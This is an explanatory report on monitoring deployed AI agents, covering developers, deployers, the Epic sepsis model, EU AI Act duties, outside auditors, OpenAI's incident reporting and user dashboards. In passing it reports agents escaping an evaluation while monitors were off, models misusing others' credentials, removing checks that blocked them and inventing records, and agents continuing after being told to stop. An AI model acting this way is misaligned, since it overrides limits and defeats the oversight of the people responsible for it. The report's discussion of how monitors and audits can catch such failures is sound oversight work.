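| Knowledge of context | How it trained the model, and how the model behaves for other customers | What the right answer was, and what a mistake costs |
| Speed of intervention | Seconds to pause a conversation, but much longer to correct the model | Seconds to block a tool or hand over to staff, once someone notices the problem |
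| Cost | Low per customer, since it already computes the activations and one team can serve everyone | Higher per conversation, since it pays for its own logs, reviewer model and staff |
| Incentive | Wants to protect its reputation, but gains from a favourable verdict on its own product | Pays for some mistakes, but may profit from others |

A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can read the activations too, but it then has to build and maintain its own probes.

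### The case for the developer

Only the developer can run probes on a closed model. This restriction matters more now that models such as GPT-6 Astra write down less of their reasoning. A deployer that wants a second check has to pay for a reviewer model to reread the conversation.

The developer also sees many more failures. Suppose an error occurs once in a million conversations. The shop, with 50,000 conversations a day, will see it about once every 20 days, and staff may take each case for a one-off. A developer with 1,000 customers of that size will see 50 cases a day, enough to notice what they have in common. OpenAI found that its AI judges could recognise a failure from users' reactions even when the users didn't realise anything was wrong. The shop could run similar judges on its own conversations, but it would need years to collect as many examples of a rare error as the developer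 sees in a day.

Once the developer has found a pattern, it can retrain the model, which fixes the problem for every customer. The shop can only rewrite its prompt, remove a tool or change supplier.

In an emergency, the developer can take a whole model offline. OpenAI's Control Room stops research jobs, but Raj reports that the company already had separate systems for taking down models that customers use. Taking down a model over a bad refund would be drastic, since it would also stop the model for every business where it works well. Pausing a single conversation does less damage, but the developer needs to know which conversation is going wrong.

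### The case against leaving it to the developer

A developer that monitors its own model writes the policy, sets the thresholds and decides which results to publish. Stricter monitoring pauses more conversations, annoys more customers and finds more failures for the developer to disclose, so the developer has a reason to be lenient.

A developer's monitoring can also fail when the developer has no wish to hide problems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Pachocki, an evaluation in July went unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Developers decide how closely to monitor a model partly by judging how dangerous it is, so if they underestimate the danger, they are likely to monitor it too lightly.

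The larger problem is that the developer often doesn't know what counts as a failure. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If a monitor flags a rejected client, someone has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated. The developer's reviewer model can check whether the agent followed its instructions, but not whether those instructions meet the bank's legal duties or whether clients the agent accepted later repaid their loans.

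The deployer's judgement isn't neutral either, because a deployer's monitoring tends to be best at finding mistakes that cost the deployer money. If the shop's agent grants refunds it shouldn't, the shop loses money and will probably investigate. But the shop saves money when the agent refuses refunds that customers are entitled to, and a manager who watches only the accounts may be pleased.

### How a hospital tested its vendor's sepsis model

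In a well-documented dispute over Epic Systems' sepsis model, a deployer found a failure that the vendor's own figures had not revealed. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, far simpler than a language model, but Epic had built it and the hospitals had to decide whether to trust it.

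Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, gives an AUROC of 0.63. They called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported, according to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

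At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Across all hospitalisations, there were 2,552 sepsis cases, of which the model caught 843 (33%) and missed 1,709. Its false-alarm rate was about 17% and its precision about 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had already acted for the rest, so the alert added little.

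Epic and the hospital identified sepsis cases differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals use billing codes to get paid, and the codes don't reliably record when a patient became ill. The Michigan team used clinical records to work out when each patient developed sepsis, so they could check whether the alert came early enough to help.

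The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which was another weakness a vendor could easily overlook. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score may partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. This improves the model's apparent accuracy without giving the doctor much new information.

Some hospitals got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. With a range that wide, even an accurate average from the vendor would have been a poor guide to how the model performed at any one hospital.

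Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address the earlier criticism, though they don't prove that the Michigan study prompted them.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

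| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites' thresholds differed so much that no single setting from Epic would have suited them all. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients.

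These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and so excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases counted as misses, the detection rate there would be about 42% instead of 60%.

The alerts also remained a burden. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence repeat alerts. They simulated a rule that blocked further alerts for eight hours after each one.

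In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one. One hospital's discovery had not been enough to get them to switch, and many health systems adopt such tools without testing them locally. Michigan had university researchers who could spend months on the question. An online shop has no such researchers, but its staff could still check a few hundred refunds against its policy.

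### What developers give deployers today

For some uses of models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI can pause a flagged conversation where the product allows and give the user information to review. Business customers can also set up a webhook, which automatically sends a message to their security team's software, as NDTV Profit reports.

OpenAI's staff don't routinely look at these cases, so an alert that reaches a shop at 2 a.m. may get no human review unless the shop has someone on call.

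Coverage also depends on how the shop connects to the model. Diario TI reports that the monitoring covers requests with tools sent through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those sent through Chat Completions, another of its software interfaces. A shop that has never received an alert should therefore check whether it can receive one. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring frontier models across most internal and external settings, but a business can't tell from that whether its own set-up is included.

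Data retention terms also limit monitoring. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep an eligible customer's prompts and replies after it has processed a request. A monitor can still examine each request, but it may lack the earlier conversations that would make the latest one suspicious. For example, an agent could give the same customer a $42 refund two days in a row, and neither request would look unusual alone.

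In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), it searches for patterns across related activity. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine them and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without the text. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to catch agents that keep working after a user has told them to stop, and people who spread an attack over several accounts.

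With this arrangement, OpenAI would know that something had triggered an alarm but could not read the conversation. The customer could read it, and would have to use its own records to investigate or to appeal against a restriction, so a customer that kept no logs would have little evidence to support an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false alarms. The company was testing the system with early customers in August and planned a wider release from September.

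Anthropic requires customers who use certain models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, while Google offers zero retention for its Gemini services only under specific conditions, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. Thirty days of records let a developer connect requests made a week apart. To catch slow failures such as loan defaults, the deployer has to keep its own records.

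### Logging, split records and too many alerts

Deployers have more to record as agents do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They argue that a bank would face impractical costs if it logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call.

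Much of that cost depends on how the bank logs the agent's work. Suppose each step adds 2 kilobytes of text, and the model receives the whole conversation again before every step. After 20 steps the transcript is 40 kilobytes, but a system that saves the full input to every model call has stored 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 kilobytes. After 200 steps the transcript is 400 kilobytes, and the saved inputs total about 40 megabytes, 100 times as much. Saving only what each step adds avoids this repetition.

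With 50,000 conversations of 20 steps, the shop would then store about 2 gigabytes a day, which is cheap. Having a reviewer model read it all costs much more. Srikumar and Nguyen say that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations at first raised the cost of running a model by more than 20%. Anthropic later cut the added computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what looked risky. Those classifiers look for forbidden content in a model's output, so monitoring for misaligned actions may not become as cheap. OpenAI's 20% for its own monitoring is probably a closer guide for now.

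Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that businesses copy network engineers, who may log one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works for estimating averages, such as the typical length of a reply. It would be a bad way to keep evidence, because if an agent misused a password once, there would be a 99.9% chance that the business had no record of it. A better compromise is to record every tool call, keep full transcripts for a short time, and save flagged transcripts and a random sample for longer.

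One firm's logs may be complete and still not show everything that happened. For the split refund, the developer has the reasoning, the shop has the tool log, and a payment company knows whether the money moved. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections from the start. The firms would also need a shared ID for each run, because even with a common format they might be unable to match a refund to the conversation that led to it.

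Even with good records, people may not keep up with the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout. AI agents may be harder to review, since a security analyst who can recognise a stolen password may not know whether a loan decision was fair. Each alert has to go to someone who understands the work, and a bank has few such people available.

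Their main advice is to match monitoring to risk, so an agent that runs compliance checks on loans gets more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. This is sensible if the business judges risk by what an agent can access as well as by its job. A meeting assistant that can open every file in the company could do a lot of harm. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

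### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides monitoring duties between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is often not the developer of the underlying model. A bank that builds its own loan-approval agent on a rented model would normally be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

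| Article | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Builds the system to record relevant events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, under Article 26 |
| 14: human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | Assigns people with the training and authority to do so, under Article 26 |
| 26: use of the system | Receives the deployer's warnings | Follows the instructions for use, monitors the system, and suspends it and warns the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk |
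| 72: post-market monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Supplies relevant data |
| 73: serious incidents | Reports them to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Tells the provider immediately, then the authority, under Article 26 |

The reporting deadline falls to ten days if someone has died and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a bank's loan agent could count.

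None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's credit or selecting job applicants. They will start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

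The Act's division of work matches what each party can see, but it makes the provider depend on the deployer. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when somebody becomes aware of it. If a hospital never compares a model's alerts with its patients' diagnoses, it won't find the cases the model missed or report them, and the vendor may continue to believe its own figures. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs for a bank's loan agent, so the bank should keep them longer where data-protection law allows.

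The law also does not settle how to monitor. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) compares the Act with NIST's report and calls for common technical standards and clearer guidance on post-market monitoring plans. Without them, two providers could both claim to comply even if one checked outcomes every week and the other only counted complaints.

The shop's service agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop would have to get the same cooperation by contract. It could ask the developer for notice before model updates, alerts about its own agent, and a contact who can investigate a failure. A small customer may have to accept standard terms instead. It should then at least record every refund the agent makes and keep its own power to block the tool.

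## What outside auditors and regulators can check

An outside auditor could run its own monitor on an operator's live traffic, test whether the operator's monitor works, or check whether staff acted on its alarms. People call all three auditing, but each needs different access and a different schedule.

| Job | Access | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor live traffic | A constant feed of messages and actions, and the power to pause a run | All the time |
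| Test the operator's monitor | Recorded runs with the monitor's scores, and a way to insert staged failures | After each new model or major change to the monitor |
| Check the response to alarms | Alert records, the time of each decision, and interviews with staff | Every few months, and after any serious incident |

Outsiders are poorly placed to monitor live traffic. To stop the shop's agent from splitting a refund, an auditor would have to see the conversation within seconds and have the power to block the payment. The auditor would also hold a second copy of every customer's messages. It would then be helping to run the system, so someone else would have to audit its work.

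Checking the response to alarms is much easier. Suppose the shop promises that staff will deal with every serious alarm within 30 minutes. The auditor picks 59 past alarms at random and checks how long staff took to block the refund tool after each one. If staff were on time in all 59 cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they meet the deadline at least 95% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). This takes days rather than months and requires no access to the model. The shop's records could be wrong, so the auditor should compare some of them with the payment company's.

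Testing the monitor takes more access and far more work.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors will miss too much if they have only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read the replies. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as code, documents, training data and internal test results.

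An auditor who can only send queries to a system has to guess which of the many possible inputs will expose a failure. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If the shop's agent refuses a strange request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

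With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would move the output most, and use this to search for failures. The auditor can also train the model further, which can reveal harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues base their argument on earlier research, not a new experiment. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, so those three had a professional interest in better access. Companies have interests too, and Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

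*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs, at minimum, queries to the system. Queries provide evidence about the actual system and let an auditor test situations that have not yet come up. They also work on any kind of model and expose fewer of the developer's secrets. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since models can recognise tests and respond differently. The two papers are otherwise compatible, because queries can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

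Developers describe a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". That leaves the developer to decide when one is appropriate.

An audit of a monitor differs from an audit of a model, because an agent's replies don't show whether anything raised an alarm.

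| Access | What the shop's auditor could do | What it could conclude | What it still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Pose as customers with broken $84 grinders | How often the agent splits refunds in these tests | Whether a monitor noticed |
| Logs and documents | Review past runs again and compare them with the alarms | Roughly what the monitor misses, and how staff responded | Whether the logs are complete |
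| Weights and activations | Replay runs and test the probes on new failures | Whether the probes work beyond the operator's own examples | Whether the operator runs them on all its traffic |
| Staff and code | Trace how runs reach the monitor, and ask who can switch it off | Whether the monitor covers what the operator claims | What nobody recorded or will discuss |

When auditors check a company's monitoring, access to staff and code can matter more than access to model weights. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation in July 2026, the company was not running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation. An engineer with a list of monitored jobs could have found this gap in minutes, but an auditor studying only the model's weights could have missed it.

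A developer can give an auditor deep access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues propose letting the auditor run any analysis it likes through an interface that doesn't let it copy the weights. This protects the developer's most valuable asset, but customers' conversations need separate protection.

### How many runs an auditor has to review

Suppose the operator with a million runs a day claims that its monitor catches 90% of off-track runs. To test the claim, the auditor needs runs that are truly off track. With 100 of them, a monitor that does catch 90% will miss about ten. Such a monitor would miss 16 or more only 4% of the time, so the auditor could reject the claim if the monitor misses 16 or more.

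| True detection rate | Chance of 16 or more misses in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |

An auditor can test the claim that a monitor catches at least 90% of off-track runs by trying it on 100 of them and rejecting the claim if it misses 16 or more. This test will usually expose a monitor that catches only 80%, but not one that catches 85%, so passing it doesn't prove the claim. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the auditor could, for example, require the monitor to catch 29 out of 29 off-track runs (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). But even a monitor with a true rate of 95% would pass that test less than a quarter of the time.

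The 100 off-track runs are hard to find. If one run in 10,000 goes off track, the auditor has to review about a million random runs to find 100. At five minutes each, that takes roughly 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. The auditor can use the other 999,900 runs to measure false alarms, but not the detection rate.

Testing a monitor depends on finding the off-track runs it missed, so reviewing only the runs it flagged won't help auditors much.

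An auditor could have its own reviewer model read the million runs and send people only the ones it flags, but that model may miss many of the same off-track runs as the monitor. If the reviewer model finds all 90 runs that the monitor caught but only five of the ten that the monitor missed, the auditor will calculate a detection rate of 90/95, or about 95%, when the true rate is 90%.

The other solution is to create failures. OpenAI does this internally with "auditor agents", which change a model's task or surroundings, observe how it responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. An outside auditor with similar access could add 100 staged failures to the operator's traffic without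 saying which runs they were. The share detected would measure how well the operator catches the kinds of failure the auditor had thought of, but real ones may be harder to spot.

An auditor should therefore combine staged failures with a random sample of unflagged traffic. At OpenAI, the auditor could start with the 5% sample the company already reviews and check a share of the verdicts.

### An outside test of OpenAI's monitoring

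METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in summer 2026 and found that OpenAI had not reviewed some of the traffic it meant to monitor. They could not have found this through queries alone. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

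The testers had much less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The testers could not independently disclose what it removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a monitor's gaps would help people evade it. But readers of the summary can't tell whether a redaction protects security or spares the company embarrassment.

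An auditor needs the right to return and check that repairs were made. The testers had not verified OpenAI's repairs. METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed everything, then corrected that statement on 29 October, and Diario TI reports that one repair was still in progress.

The test was also slow compared with the system it examined. It ended on 11 August, and the summary appeared ten weeks later. It assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and the company had since expanded that monitoring. An audit this slow can reveal a lasting fault in how a company monitors, but it can't stop a run in progress.

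OpenAI's usual terms also limit what testers can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract treats even an assessor's own results as confidential if they came from an unreleased model. Several assessors have published reports under these terms, but outsiders can't know what, if anything, the company refused to approve.

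### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can follow changes they would miss on a short visit. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Anthropic has since come close to that standard with METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

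OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its agreement with Apollo Research is the most similar to Anthropic's arrangement, but it gives OpenAI more control. thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Employees can share most information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo can ask for others |
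| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact a few predefined kinds of information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| After a redaction | METR can say whether it thinks the redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need logs showing this or OpenAI's confirmation. If it had no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true account of something that left no records.

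Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's monitors missed. Transluce, another research organisation, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

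Much of this work could test OpenAI's monitors. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That includes whether staff respond to alarms as its rules require, which would take less work to check than almost anything on the list.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, but the November terms fall short of what Altman promised.

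Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

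More time on site would help outside auditors. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident spent only six days at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and it acknowledged that their judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Six people working for four months will still need AI systems to read most of the logs, and they should publish how often those systems make mistakes.

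### Laws, accords and investigations

The embedded evaluators depend on promises that the companies could withdraw. The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

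Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Yearly audits are frequent enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but too infrequent to be the only test of a monitor. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had published system cards for GPT-6.2 by December, so a monitor could pass its audit and then be used for most of the year on models the auditor hadn't examined.

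California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a customer or regulator find out who carried out an audit, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor is competent or had enough access.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Without a company's invitation, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit investigations better than continuous monitoring. They also mainly concern models on the EU market, so the Commission may have less power over an internal research model like the one that escaped in July.

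US authorities can investigate under more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into several AI developers, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that it would not give an assessor voluntarily, but only after something has gone wrong, and it may take years.

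### OpenAI's reports on its own failures

OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published in September 2026, lets outsiders learn about failures without an audit. The company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. OpenAI now intends to publish cases even before it has explained or fixed them.

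Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then examine what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

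The most serious cases are therefore likely to have no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have needed a larger investigation, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Leaving the deadline open can be reasonable, since the company may first have to warn a victim or close a security hole. But the EU's rules for high-risk systems will set a deadline even for serious incidents.

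OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It warns that the reports describe individual incidents and don't show how often misalignment occurs. The six reports could come from six cases OpenAI found or from 600. Readers can't infer the total from California's figure of 80 incidents, because the state may count different things.

An auditor could make these reports much more informative. If employees flagged 40 cases and OpenAI published six, the auditor could read the other 34 and report whether the company applied its criteria consistently. The auditor would need clear criteria for this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

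### Who pays the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But an assessor that wants another contract or continued access still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

Other business ties make this worse. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire, which will work inside OpenAI, sells the kind of software it will use there.

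Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But regulators choose those examiners, and the banks can't send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

AI regulators could copy this part of banking too, by choosing the auditors and paying them from a fee charged to developers. That would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it wouldn't ease the shortage of people who understand frontier models and have never worked for their developers. Audits would also still be expensive, because someone has to find or stage the failures.

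The Straits Times reports that companies also worry that evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. Having evaluators work on supervised devices and preventing them from copying material reduces that risk. A regulator could receive the full findings, while the public version leaves out anything that would help an attacker. It should still state what access the auditor had, how many off-track cases the auditor tested, how many the monitor caught, and what the company refused to let the auditor see or publish.

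## What end users can see, and what monitoring costs them

End users see less of an AI system than its developer, its deployer or an auditor, but they know best what they wanted from it. If one of the shop's customers asks to exchange a coffee grinder and the agent orders a second one, the customer will see the mistake as soon as the confirmation arrives. A reviewer model might not flag the same record. Better tools could help users catch more failures, but checking takes time and attention. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because software reads their conversations, and sometimes staff do too.

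### The proposal for a chatbot dashboard

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have a display beside the conversation that shows part of the model's internal state, much as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They assumed that neural networks contain representations people can interpret, and that simplified readings of these would help ordinary users.

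They thought two kinds of reading would be useful in almost any system. The User Model is the chatbot's internal picture of the person it is talking to, including traits such as age or gender. The System Model is its picture of itself and what it is doing, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction.

Portuguese speakers can sometimes see the effects of the User Model, because the language often requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used the masculine form for a user who wanted help choosing formal clothes, then switched to the feminine when she mentioned a dress. An English speaker would not have noticed the switch. Users may want to know what a chatbot assumes about their age or country before they act on advice that depends on it.

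Viégas and Wattenberg argue that even an unreliable display can help. The screen in a Tesla sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes when those cars are stopped at a red light, which reminds the driver that the car's perception is imperfect. The driver can spot the error by looking out of the window. A chatbot user can't check a display against the model's internal state in this way, so a steady but wrong reading could go unnoticed.

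Viégas and Wattenberg called the argument in their 2023 essay "tentative and untested". In a later version, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they add that common instruments could lead to safety standards, much as speedometers make speed limits workable.

### The first test with users

The first test came from their own lab. Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard for the open-weight model LLaMa2Chat-13B (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). The dashboard showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

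The researchers trained probes on artificial conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. To estimate an attribute, the program added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe to the activations at its last token. Users could also change an estimate, for example by fixing "male" at 100%. The program then pushed the model's activations in the matching direction and generated a new answer.

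These changes had large effects. The researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched 93% to 100% of the altered answers to the attributes they had set. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

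Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after he lowered the socioeconomic status in his settings. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A single regenerated answer can differ by chance, so users checking for bias should repeat the comparison several times.

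Even when the dashboard was wrong about a person, it could accurately show how the chatbot was treating them. It classified one man as female, and the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. Knowing this is useful but can be unpleasant. Five participants were uncomfortable that the system was inferring their demographics at all, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of such estimates for advertising.

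Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly. That is a poor reason to trust its answers, since a chatbot can get a user's age right and still give a made-up train time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard helped people catch factual errors. Their participants were also mostly students and researchers, and nine of the 19 had doctorates.

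### Larger studies of activation displays

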